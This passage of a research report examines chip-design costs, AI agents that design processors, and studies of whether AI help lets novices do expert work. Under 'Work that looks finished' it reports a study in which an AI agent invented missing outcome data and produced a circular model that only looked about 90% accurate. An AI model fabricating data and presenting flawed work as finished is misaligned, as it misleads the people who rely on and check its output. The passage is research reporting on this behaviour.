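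The best-known estimates of design costs for newer chips come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* says the IBS numbers are maximum costs, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a later IBS estimate. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbies for US chip companies, which gives it a reason to stress how expensive their work is. On the other side, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* calls a widely shown cost chart incorrect, but it relies on start-ups that SemiAnalysis has worked with. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), an academic paper, argues that custom AI chips pay for themselves, so a low cost estimate helps its argument.

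| Generation | Estimated design cost | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm (2006) | about $30 million | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| 28 nm | about $40 million | IBS, in ETNews |
| 7 nm | up to $217 million | IBS, in ETNews |
| 7 nm | $50–75 million | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 nm | about $35 million | *Chiplet Cloud* |
| 5 nm | up to $416 million | IBS, in ETNews |
| 5 nm (2020) | over $540 million | Semiconductor Industry Association |
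| 2 nm | $725 million | IBS, in Tom's Hardware |

The estimates for 7 nm differ by a factor of six, so none of them is very reliable as a price. They probably cover different kinds of chip, since a start-up's accelerator for one kind of calculation is a smaller job than a phone processor with dozens of functions. The direction of the trend is much less doubtful. In the 2 nm estimate, software and verification account for $468 million of the $725 million, or 65%, and choosing and wiring gates can only be part of the rest. No design program can remove the separate cost of masks, which SemiAnalysis puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars a set for generations from 90 to 45 nm and about $40 million at 3 nm.

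### More checking and fewer first-time successes

A design team learns how good its checking was when the first chips come back from the factory. If the chips have a serious fault, the team has to correct the design, pay for at least some new masks and wait months for another batch. First-silicon success means the first version was good enough to go into production.

The main source on this is a survey that Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens EDA, one of the three big suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs, ready-made chips that users can reconfigure with code. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported first-silicon success, down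 from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022.

Siemens sells verification software, and the executive whom Flaherty quotes was presenting a new set of AI verification tools. To reduce bias, Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), but it wrote the questions and analysed the answers itself. It also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes the fall since 2020 hard to interpret. That change does not affect the drop from 14.4% to 5%, which is probably too big to be chance. But the 2026 sample leaned heavily towards processors and AI accelerators, which are some of the hardest chips to get right.

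A chip that fails in its first version can also be fixed in a later one. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Intel was on the twelfth version of one server processor and still revising it. Intel could afford those revisions, but the cost of one or two could end a small firm's project at the leading edge.

Verification has grown faster than design as an occupation. Siemens EDA's *Part 8* (2022) estimated that demand for verification engineers had risen by 6.2% a year since 2007 and demand for designers by 2.7%, or about 150% and 50% over the 15 years. By 2022 an average project had one verification engineer for every designer, and five to one was not unusual for processors. Designers spent 49% of their time on verification, so in a team with equal numbers of both, verification took about three-quarters of the engineering hours. Most firms now use AI for some of this work, but only 9.0% of participants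 in Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) described AI as broadly integrated.

### Harder chips, or new work from the tools?

The tools improved enormously, yet the industry needed more experts. One explanation is that firms used the gain to design harder chips, much as Adler found with aircraft engines. Another is that the tools themselves create expert work, because someone has to set them up, write instructions for them and interpret the results.

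One unusual project allows a partial test because it had almost no team. *Epiphany-V* (Olofsson, 2016) describes a 16 nm chip with 1,024 processors and 4.5 billion transistors. Andreas Olofsson did 4,100 of the roughly 5,100 hours of engineering, and a colleague and three contractors did the rest. A fully automated process turned his code into a finished layout in 18 to 30 hours on a single server he had bought in 2010. Getting the EDA tools to work together took three of the project's ten months, as long as writing the circuit code. The tools therefore create a lot of skilled work, but they saved far more, given that Olofsson's point of comparison was a team of 100 engineers.

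He had reason to present the result favorably, since DARPA was funding the project and one of its goals was to cut design costs a hundredfold. He also wrote the paper before any chips had come back from the factory. Still, releasing a layout on that scale is remarkable. He had been designing this family of chips since 2008, and he kept the job manageable by repeating one processor 1,024 times, a choice that takes experience. The tools let one expert replace most of a team, but they would not have enabled a novice to do the same.

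The survey also points towards harder chips as the main cause. Siemens EDA observes that projects built mostly from already checked blocks typically spend very little time on verification, while those with a lot of new circuitry spend a great deal. Both use the same sort of software, so the novelty of the design must account for much of the difference. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) adds that first-time success stayed fairly stable for most of the past 20 years while designs grew, as if better methods were just about keeping up. It suggests that more failures now come from untested interactions between hardware and software, but does not claim to have proven this.

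The two explanations overlap in verification. Logic synthesis made new circuitry easy to design, and all of it needs checking. In Autor and Thompson's terms, software took over the drawing and left people with a harder task. But a simple chip needs fewer specialists today than in 1978, which suggests that the tools don't create expert work regardless of the chip. Most of the added demand for specialists comes from designing more ambitious chips.

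Strong tools have not made experience unnecessary for newcomers to chip design. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands have begun to design their own chips, and Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first-time success has fallen especially steeply among them. These firms have plenty of money and can buy the same design software as anyone else. Unusual designs may explain part of the fall, but inexperience very likely contributes too.

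### Why it worked for chips

Electronic design automation (EDA) reduced the expertise needed for simple chips but made advanced ones more demanding to design. The reduction depended on features of the chip industry that other kinds of engineering may lack.

Standard design rules came first. With Conway's two pages of rules, a designer could work out what a factory could make without knowing how the factory made it. Designers sent their drawings to the factory in a common file format, and the one most of the industry uses dates from 1978. Makers of mechanical parts also have standard file formats, but they have no short list of rules that guarantees a machinist can cut any part that follows them.

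Automation also required results that software could check. Digital circuits use only ones and zeros, so a program can predict what a layout will do before anyone builds it. Automation got much less far with analogue and radio circuits, whose signals vary continuously, even though the same industry designs them, often for the same factories. Software could not settle whether those designs were right, so specialists were still needed. In 2011 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) still listed automatic design of analogue circuits as a problem to solve, and argued that analogue engineers needed to understand the algorithms inside their tools to choose and use them well.

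Finally, designers needed a factory willing to build an outsider's chip. Shared production runs made this affordable, and by mid-1982 a trade magazine listed 38 companies offering such services. The arrangement also gave the factory, and the government behind it, a say in who took part. MOSIS at first accepted designs only from within the United States, which today also restricts exports of some EDA software. Australia, Germany, France and other countries responded by setting up their own services. Soviet engineers could read Mead and Conway's textbook in an unauthorised Russian edition, but they could not have their designs made through MOSIS.

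## What AI design agents can do now, and for whom

Electronic design automation (EDA) software took over most of the drawing in chip design, but a person still had to run it. AI agents can now run it instead. In 2026, they have taken small processors from a page of requirements to a finished layout overnight without human intervention. But nearly all the people who got such results already knew how to design a chip, and very few of the designs have been built.

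### How an agent designs a chip

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), from the start-up Verkor, is one of the most detailed accounts of an agent working on a chip. It describes how the company's agent built a small processor based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use.

The agent began with a written design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the planned circuit, one clock cycle at a time. It then wrote the code and a test for each block, and moved on only when the test passed. Next it joined the blocks, ran whole programs on the simulated processor, and compared the results with those of Spike, a free program that works out what any RISC-V processor should do. Finally it ran the layout tools, looked up which signals arrived too late, and rewrote the code to shorten their paths.

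One bug shows how the loop works. A processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one. If the current instruction is a jump to another part of the program, the processor has to discard what it has just fetched. In one test, the third number that the processor stored was wrong and went to the wrong place. The agent turned the recorded signals into a table, wrote a short script to search it, and found that the number came from an instruction right after a jump, which the processor had failed to discard because its discarding logic was broken. In such cases, the agent routinely wrote a fix and reran the test.

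Timing reports also exposed the agent's misconceptions, though after some wasted effort. At one point the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if it were writing ordinary software. Circuit code describes parts that all work at once, so the number of lines is a poor guide to delay. The survey *Closing the Loop* attributes the unreliability of AI-written circuit code largely to missing feedback of this kind, since the code is grammatical but nobody has simulated it or measured its speed, size and power use.

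A rough calculation gives an idea of what the feedback is worth. Suppose a design has 20 blocks and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without tests, the whole design works with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose that tests catch a share *c* of the faulty blocks and that the agent rewrites a block until it passes. The chance that an accepted block is right becomes

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *c*))

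If the tests catch everything, all 20 blocks end up right. If *c* is 0.8, each block is right 98% of the time and the whole design is right 64% of the time. If *c* is 0.18, the whole design is right only 17% of the time, which is hardly better than with no testing.

The last value of *c* has some empirical basis. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had their agent write assertions, which are rules that a circuit must never break, for 83 real designs. These caught 18.3% of deliberately planted faults, against 10.2% for the baseline. A full test suite would include other kinds of checks and should catch far more, but the result shows that an agent that writes its own tests can write weak ones.

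Design Conductor had much better checks because it could compare its results with correct ones from Spike. Verkor's later designs also had existing references to check against. For an encryption circuit, the agent compared its output with a standard cryptography library, and for a unit that adds numbers, it ran 918,000 test cases against a model built on a well-known numerical library. Experts had written and tested those references long before. If nobody has modelled a device, the agent has to write the reference model as well as the design. It can misread the request the same way in both, so comparing them may not reveal the mistake.

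### Eight chips in 90 minutes

Krupp and colleagues asked 18 high-school students in Germany to design chips that draw something on a monitor, which gave the students a simple way to check their work. They worked in groups of two or three, with a 15-minute introduction and 75 minutes for design. Four had programmed before, four had some experience with electronics, and three had heard of chip design.

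Each group described what it wanted to a chat program, pasted the code into a browser-based simulator, looked at the picture and asked for changes. The two groups that made cars started with a plain square and built up to a car that a user could steer. The simplest design was a blue square in 41 lines of code, and the longest was a unicorn catching a carrot in 126 lines. All eight designs passed the simulation, and free software turned them into chip layouts for a 130-nanometre process, a generation that was new in the early 2000s.

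The organisers had settled most of the engineering beforehand. Every design had to drive a monitor, and a ready-made block produced the necessary timing signals. The chat program's instructions fixed the external connections and included sample designs, each with a description of what it drew. The layout steps ran automatically from a template. Each finished design would occupy one or more small tiles on a chip shared with hundreds of others, so the students did not have to arrange packaging, power supply or access to a factory.

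The students had trouble with problems that the preparation didn't cover. A tree with falling leaves always looked right in the simulator, but its code contained constructs that software cannot turn into gates. Fixing them took several rounds of error messages and corrections. The tree and a jumping stick figure were also too big for one tile. The solution was to change a settings file, but the chat program could not guide the students to it, and an instructor had to help. Without the instructor, the score would probably have been six out of eight.

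The study had no control group, so it could not measure how much of the success came from AI. A fair comparison would give similar students the same platform without the chat program, and let them alter the sample designs or use the existing graphical tools for beginners. The service behind the platform, Tiny Tapeout, had helped people get more than 2,000 designs manufactured since 2022, so cheap production and automatic layout had already made chip design much more accessible. Still, 14 of the students had never programmed, and the designs averaged 80 lines of a specialised hardware language. Those students probably would not have written that much in 75 minutes by themselves.

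The students could judge the result unaided, because anyone can see whether a unicorn is catching a carrot. Very few people can see whether a processor has mishandled a jump, so the students' success is weak evidence about chips of that kind. The study also did not go as far as manufactured chips. On the other hand, it predates the models of 2026, and the students had to copy code between programs by hand, work that a novice today could largely leave to an agent.

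### A processor from 219 words, and a repeat for $9.80

Verkor's only instructions to Design Conductor for its processor were in a 219-word document. It specified a five-stage pipeline, ruled out an optional instruction format, stated how far into each clock cycle the input signals would arrive, and capped the average number of cycles per instruction at 1.5. Krishna and colleagues found that without the cap, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. With it, the agent built a cycle counter into its tests and checked its own work. Someone who did not know what 1.5 cycles per instruction means could not have written that requirement or noticed that it was missing.

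After 12 hours the agent had a layout that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, slightly below the requested 1.6 GHz. Verkor compares the design's performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layout followed the rules of ASAP7, an imaginary 7-nanometre process that universities use for research, so no factory could have made the chip from this layout. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, Verkor estimated that a production-ready chip would still require five to ten human experts.

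Because Verkor has a product to promote, that admission is more credible than its speed comparisons. Krishna and colleagues go further, writing that for complex designs the agent needs "architects experienced in a given design area" to get good results. Taken literally, this means that even an engineer who has spent years on memory chips might not be the right person to steer it through a processor design. The group forecasts that experts will get more done, and pictures its customers as existing teams of 100 or more people that would split into small groups, each taking a different chip from idea to layout.

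By May, Verkor had rebuilt the system around newer models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents four further designs. The largest, which took 80 hours, is an accelerator for language models that keeps part of their working memory compressed, using a method Google had announced in March. Critics had suspected that the first processor owed something to free RISC-V designs in the training data of the models Verkor used. That data would have contained no accelerator of this kind, as far as Verkor knew, because nobody had yet built hardware for Google's method.

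The new version could also write its own specification from a looser request, one of the tasks that had needed an expert. The request was still technical. It specified the target device, the clock rate, the number format and which arithmetic exceptions to ignore. For another of the four designs, a feature added to an existing network switch, the instructions were well over a page long. Human review had become the main bottleneck, and the only remedy Verkor had found was for human designers to think through the main constraints in advance.

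Verkor selected these four designs from a larger number of trials and does not report how many of the others failed. The limits of what the company's computers could simulate also restricted testing. In the test that ran a complete language model on the simulated accelerator, the model could handle only 64 tokens at a time, or roughly 50 words.

Meanwhile, one person had repeated much of the original project on a desktop computer. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used publicly available models through a consumer Claude subscription, along with free layout software. Four runs took a total of 2 hours and 34 minutes, with no human help after each one started. The AI use would have cost $9.80 at list prices. Two of the runs laid out a five-stage processor on ASAP7, at 1.50 and 1.55 GHz, and the design passed the same 40 standard tests before and after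 layout. The runs used about 25 million tokens, compared with the "many tens of billions" that Krishna and colleagues mention.

Hsu's processor was easier to build because it had no multiplier and the agent adapted its layout settings from a ready-made template for a processor of the same class. The run that produced the 1.55 GHz figure narrowly missed its target. Verkor's agent also built and compared several versions, which explains some of the difference in tokens. Each design had only one run, so it is impossible to tell how much luck affected the results, although Hsu mentions a separate series of ten runs in which the agent averaged 2.8 coding errors per run and always reached a clean layout.

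Even allowing generously for these caveats, an individual can now afford to design a simple processor with an agent. It is harder to say whether a lack of expertise still prevents it. Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines for each run and devised a three-stage scheme for checking the results, which requires an understanding of processors. A chat model could presumably draft such a specification for anyone who asked. But a textbook processor is close to the best case for an agent, because free designs, a reference simulator and a standard test suite already exist.

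### How often agents finish

Companies and inventors publish the runs that worked. Benchmarks also count the others, and their results are a good deal less flattering.

In July 2026, Deng, Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on only the second half of chip design, from finished circuit code to layout (*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*). They gave the agents the code of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, and had them use commercial chip-design tools under two speed targets. They compared three kinds of agent and four AI models. Written guidance on chip design improved the agents' grasp of single steps but did not make them reliable over the whole process. Agents that got about equally far differed by up to a factor of 141 in how much they achieved for the time and money spent.

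A major source of failure was that agents used the wrong form of a command. Engineers control EDA tools through typed commands, and the correct form can depend on the tool's version or the mode in which it is running. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which tested 11 models on 353 layout tasks, showed the same weakness. The models understood the concepts far better than they operated the tools.

This probably explains much of the difference between Deng's results and Hsu's. Hsu's agent ran a packaged sequence of free programs that came with a working example, whereas Deng's agents had to operate professional tools themselves. A mismatched command is a minor problem for an engineer who has used the tool for years, but a novice may not recognise it as the problem.

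This failure is also one that a toolmaker can remove. Synopsys, which sold the first logic-synthesis program, now has seven specialized agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026, as Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. The agents work alongside customers' own models and data, so companies that already design chips will benefit first.

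Newer benchmarks start from a specification. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, likened relying on high scores from older, easier tests to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) set a harder test, giving six agents 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks and independently checking the finished layouts. Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones qualified. Agents often produced a valid design but lost it while trying to improve it, or found a fault and failed to repair it. The analogue result is surprising because analogue circuits had been hard to automate for decades. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the results do not show that analogue design is now easier for agents than digital design, but analogue specialists can no longer assume that agents cannot do their work.

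The best models score about 25 out of 100 on *AIChipBench* (2026), which covers AI accelerators. This score makes their performance look worse than it is, because it multiplies the share of designs that work by the share of existing designs that the agent improves. An agent that succeeded half the time at each would score 25.

A 25% success rate is more useful to an expert than to a novice. If every run had an independent one-in-four chance, ten runs would produce at least one good design 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because agents fail some tasks every time. The user also has to identify the good design, which Wong's independent checks did for the benchmark. An expert can set up such checks, but a novice gains little from having ten layouts instead of one if they all look finished.

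### Designs that ran on hardware

Between simulation and manufacture, engineers can cheaply test a design by loading it onto an FPGA, a ready-made chip that users can reconfigure. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo had agents develop a very simple processor into one that can handle three instructions at once and run them out of order. The humans set the goals, suggested the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents did the detailed design. In the records for three of the changes, the humans sent 11 messages to the lead agent, and the agents ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts.

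On a standard test, the finished processor did 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published free design in the comparison, but it used more than twice as much circuitry.

One of the agents' modifications saved time in a short test of 10 rounds, but over 8,000 rounds on the FPGA board the processor needed 10% more clock ticks than it had before the change. The slowdown began at round 238, when a circuit that predicts delays got stuck in one state. Preparing and running the board test took 24.5 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for the same test in simulation. Both gave the same tick count.

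In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced a more ambitious design, an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced and checked the design in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA. The company's claim that it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots, is a projection, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). The company took measurements from the FPGA version, which runs at 250 MHz, and used them to estimate how a chip made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process would perform.

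A few designs with AI-written code have gone to manufacture. Itoh and Kadomoto cite ChatCPU, which reported the tape-out of a RISC-V processor, and Hsu cites ChipChat, whose small tape-out took extensive human guidance. Turning a checked chip layout into an object mostly takes money and access to a factory, which is much less true of mechanical parts.

### Mechanical parts

A digital circuit suppresses small disturbances, so a simulation can match the hardware clock cycle for clock cycle. Small variations do affect a bracket. How far it bends depends on the exact alloy, how tight the bolts are and whether the printer left a hollow inside. Even if a CAD file opens without errors, matches the requested shape and passes a simulated load test, the part can still warp during printing, as some of the weather station's parts did.

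Current tests of AI-generated CAD mostly stop at simulation. Zhang and colleagues judged their clamps and coin sorters in simulated physics, and the stent's improvement was also in computed strain. The agents clearly benefit from this feedback loop, which also works for chips, but the simulation only approximates how the object will behave.

One of the best-documented cases of a software-generated part that people built, tested and used is 20 years old. In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that look like bent paper clips. An evolutionary program had designed the antennas by generating wire shapes, simulating the radio signal from each, and keeping and varying the best ones over many generations. Engineers then made prototypes and measured them in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the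 antenna's requirements changed too, so the team ran the program again.

The people who operated the program were specialists in antennas and evolutionary computing. They decided which shapes the program could try and how to score them, and they knew how to measure the result. An antenna is also a favourable example, because simulations of radio waves around a thin wire are accurate and a prototype costs little. Today's agents can do more of the set-up than that program could, but somebody still has to make the part and check whether the simulation was right.

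Physical tests also take much longer than digital ones. An agent that needs 100 attempts can finish them in a day and a half if each check takes 20 minutes, but it needs almost two years if each attempt means a week of making and testing a part. Agents therefore learn much less from physical tests, and it matters more which few designs people choose to build.

### Who was at the controls

Sorted by user and by how far the work got, the results look like this:

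| Result | Who steered it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Display chips, Krupp and colleagues | Novices, with a prepared platform and an instructor | Layout |
| First processor, Krishna and colleagues | Experts | Layout for an imaginary process |
| Accelerator, Krishna and colleagues | Experts | FPGA layout, tested in simulation |
| Low-cost processor, Hsu | One person able to specify and check a processor | Layout, partly for an imaginary process |
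| Small system on a chip, Wang and colleagues | Experts at the start, nobody afterwards | Layout that passed physical checks |
| Three-instruction processor, Itoh and Kadomoto | Experts | Ran on an FPGA |
| Redwood, Architect Labs | Two chip architects | Ran on an FPGA |
| Mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues | Researchers who set the requirements | Simulation |
| Stent, Starostina and colleagues | Engineers who built the set-up | Simulation |
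| Satellite antenna, NASA | Experts | Built, tested and flown |

The table has no clear example of an adjacent specialist, though Hsu might be one, depending on how much chip layout the author had done before. These projects therefore provide little evidence for or against the view that AI mainly fills gaps in skilled teams.

The pattern weakly supports the view that AI amplifies experts, because the engineers who build design agents mostly test them themselves. None of these projects measured how many untrained people could build a working device with a current agent and no prepared platform. The work with students comes closest to such a trial, and most of the students did better than their experience would have suggested.

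## Who gains more from AI help, and who can spot its errors

To test fairly whether AI lets beginners do expert work, researchers would give the same AI to people of different skill levels and compare what they produce. Hardly anyone has done this for hardware, but researchers have done it for customer support, article writing and data analysis, and on a small scale for clothing and wearable sensors. Their results bear on the third premise of the argument that AI widens access, which is that people without expertise can use what AI supplies and notice its errors.

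### Improving most and finishing the job

Most studies report who improves most. For estimates of misuse, it matters more who ends up able to do the whole job, and that can be a different group. Suppose that building a device takes three stages, each scored out of 100, and that the device works only if the builder scores at least 70 on all of them. With invented scores, the effect of AI might look like this:

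| User | Requirements | Design | Checking | Average gain | Device works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15 → 65 | 5 → 85 | 10 → 30 | 50 | No, with or without AI |
| Adjacent specialist | 60 → 80 | 30 → 85 | 60 → 75 | 30 | Only with AI |
| Expert | 90 → 90 | 80 → 95 | 85 → 85 | 5 | Yes, with or without AI |

The novice gains ten times as much as the expert but still fails. The finished drawings alone would not show this, because the novice's design is as good as the adjacent specialist's. If a later tool raised the novice's requirements and checking scores to 70, an average gain of only 15 more points, the novice would succeed too. Similarly, in Autor and Thompson's model of jobs, who can enter a job depends on the hardest task that remains.

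### Large gains for beginners, uncertain ones for experts

The best-known evidence that beginners gain most from AI help comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 support staff as their company introduced, in stages, an early assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies during live chats. On average, staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more, while the best staff gained little speed and lost a little quality. Staff with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as staff without it who had more than six months' experience. A newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

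These beginners were employees learning the job they were hired to do, and a customer could usually tell them whether a fix had worked. The result shows that AI can shorten training, but it is much weaker evidence about people with no training, or about tasks where nobody says whether the answer was right.

The measured effect of AI on experts' work has been changing as the tools improve. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

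METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, then ran another with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

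Experts therefore probably gain more than they did in early 2025, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more. METR's trials included no beginners, so they can't show whether experts or beginners gain more. They do show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. A similar problem affects METR (2026)'s survey, in which 349 technical workers gave median estimates of a 3 times gain in speed and a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value they created with AI. Even if both estimates are accurate, people used some of the extra speed for work they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

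### Why a related background helps

An experiment at IG, a British trading company, compared groups that correspond quite well to experts, adjacent specialists and novices. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI could help employees do a job that belonged to colleagues with a different occupation. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the participants were 12 web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for IG's website, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. Everyone had to plan an article and then write it. The researchers randomly gave some of them AI, and IG executives scored the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's article give these averages:

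| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

AI eliminated the differences between the groups in planning. In writing, it raised the marketing specialists to the analysts' level, but the technology specialists scored about the same with AI as without it. They did save time, since participants averaged 22 minutes on the writing task with AI and 87 without it.

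Vendraminelli and colleagues explain this by knowledge distance, or how far a person's knowledge is from what the task needs. Someone whose knowledge is close to the task can ask for the right thing, recognise a good answer and fix a bad one. The marketing specialists had not written such articles before, but they knew what the articles were meant to achieve. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, describe how technology specialists made the AI's text worse by editing it as if it were technical documentation. They cut persuasive language, shortened articles below the length that suits search engines, and deleted lines asking readers to act. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

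Other technology specialists simply pasted in what the AI had written. Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people outside their own field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". They may catch a blatant error, but they generally can't improve the output.

That explanation also suggests that the barrier could fall where the AI's work needs little repair. In planning, the technology specialists with AI beat the analysts without it, so the AI's work was already good enough there. The experiment dates from 2024, and better models may since have reached that level in writing. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as models improve. With only 12 web analysts split between two conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference between them and the marketing staff.

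*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports on researchers who work in two fields. Of these, 80% were highly confident in their main field and only 27% in their second. They found AI most helpful in the field they knew less well. It told one researcher little that was new in her established field, but in natural language processing it named unfamiliar concepts that she could then look up. She already knew how to check its answers from doing research elsewhere. However, these are the participants' own impressions, and the METR trial is a good reason not to rely on such impressions.

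### When less experienced designers use AI

Two small studies come closer to engineering. One, *TailorCoPilot* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns garment patterns, the flat pieces from which a factory sews clothes. Changing one piece often requires changing others. In a preliminary study, a novice moved a dart, a fold that shapes the cloth, but did not adjust the seam that depended on it, and the garment failed in simulation. The paper's AI assistant proposes pattern edits step by step and shows the result on a virtual figure.

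Ten novices and ten people with some training used both the assistant and other software of their choice. Experts rated the quality of the resulting patterns from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced them. The novices averaged 1.62 with the other software and 3.92 with the assistant, while the partly trained users averaged 2.87 and 4.27. As in the invented example, the novices gained more but still finished lower. Novices with the assistant did much better than partly trained users without it, which is some of the clearest evidence that a design assistant can lower the skill needed for a limited task. The two groups used different software for comparison, so the difference between their gains is less certain than the gains themselves.

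The assistant's ability came from experts, so the novices using it were in effect relying on their know-how. Sun and colleagues trained it on 56 step-by-step examples from textbooks and 37 recordings of professionals at work, which a company made with the professionals' consent. On 15 hard tasks, the underlying AI model solved none without this material, 3 with the textbook examples, and 10 with both the examples and the recordings.

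The other study had three designers place four bending sensors on a tight shirt so that a computer could estimate the angles of the wearer's shoulder. For each layout, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design*, fitted the sensors, had a volunteer move, and measured the average error. These were the designers' best results after revising a layout, first alone and then with AI:

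| Designer | Best error alone | Best error after revising with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2 years' experience | 10.08° | 6.86° |
| Intermediate, 4 years | 5.84° | 7.83° |
| Senior, 8 years | 6.33° | 12.75° |

The AI's first layout had an error of 10.94°, lower than any designer's first attempt. The senior designer then asked for changes to all four sensors, based on muscle anatomy. The error went up, and the designer stopped. The junior designer made small suggestions, such as moving sensors a little towards the chest, and improved the layout twice.

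A study of three designers and one wearer cannot establish a general rule. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the junior's improvement. The junior was also an electrical engineer with relevant experience, so the result shows a specialist from a neighbouring field catching up. The set-up was unusually helpful too, because a measurement after every change showed whether it had worked, and the designers did not have to spot errors from the layout alone.

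### Work that looks finished

Without such a measurement, the user has to find the errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same AI agent and 30 minutes to do a test that a company had used to hire data scientists. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The test was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and this was stated in the instructions.

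When it worked alone, the agent invented the missing information. For example, it might have labelled people who worked long hours as likely to leave, then predicted those labels from their working hours. The resulting model appeared to be right about 90% of the time, but it had only reproduced the agent's own rule and could not predict who would actually leave.

Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of them did not notice that theirs had this circular flaw. The 11 were seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts who got that far. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists, so expertise helped, but far from reliably.

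The experts scored 51% on questions about their work afterwards, compared with 22% for the novices, but the novices' submissions were about 15% more complete. Participants who left more decisions to the agent, including some experts, completed more of the work but understood less of it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

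Trust in AI made people more confident in the result, but the work of those who trusted it was no better. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues asked participants to find faults in a prepared analysis. Seventy per cent spotted a bad choice that the text stated openly. The numbers beside the text showed almost no relationship, but nobody noticed that the text left this out.

The time limit probably made this worse, since job applicants had been given several days for the same test. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. But the study gives some reason to doubt that a related background is enough to spot an AI's errors. Several of the novices were software engineers with plenty of coding experience, and they still missed a flaw in the reasoning behind the code.

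### Hartford and Sleipner

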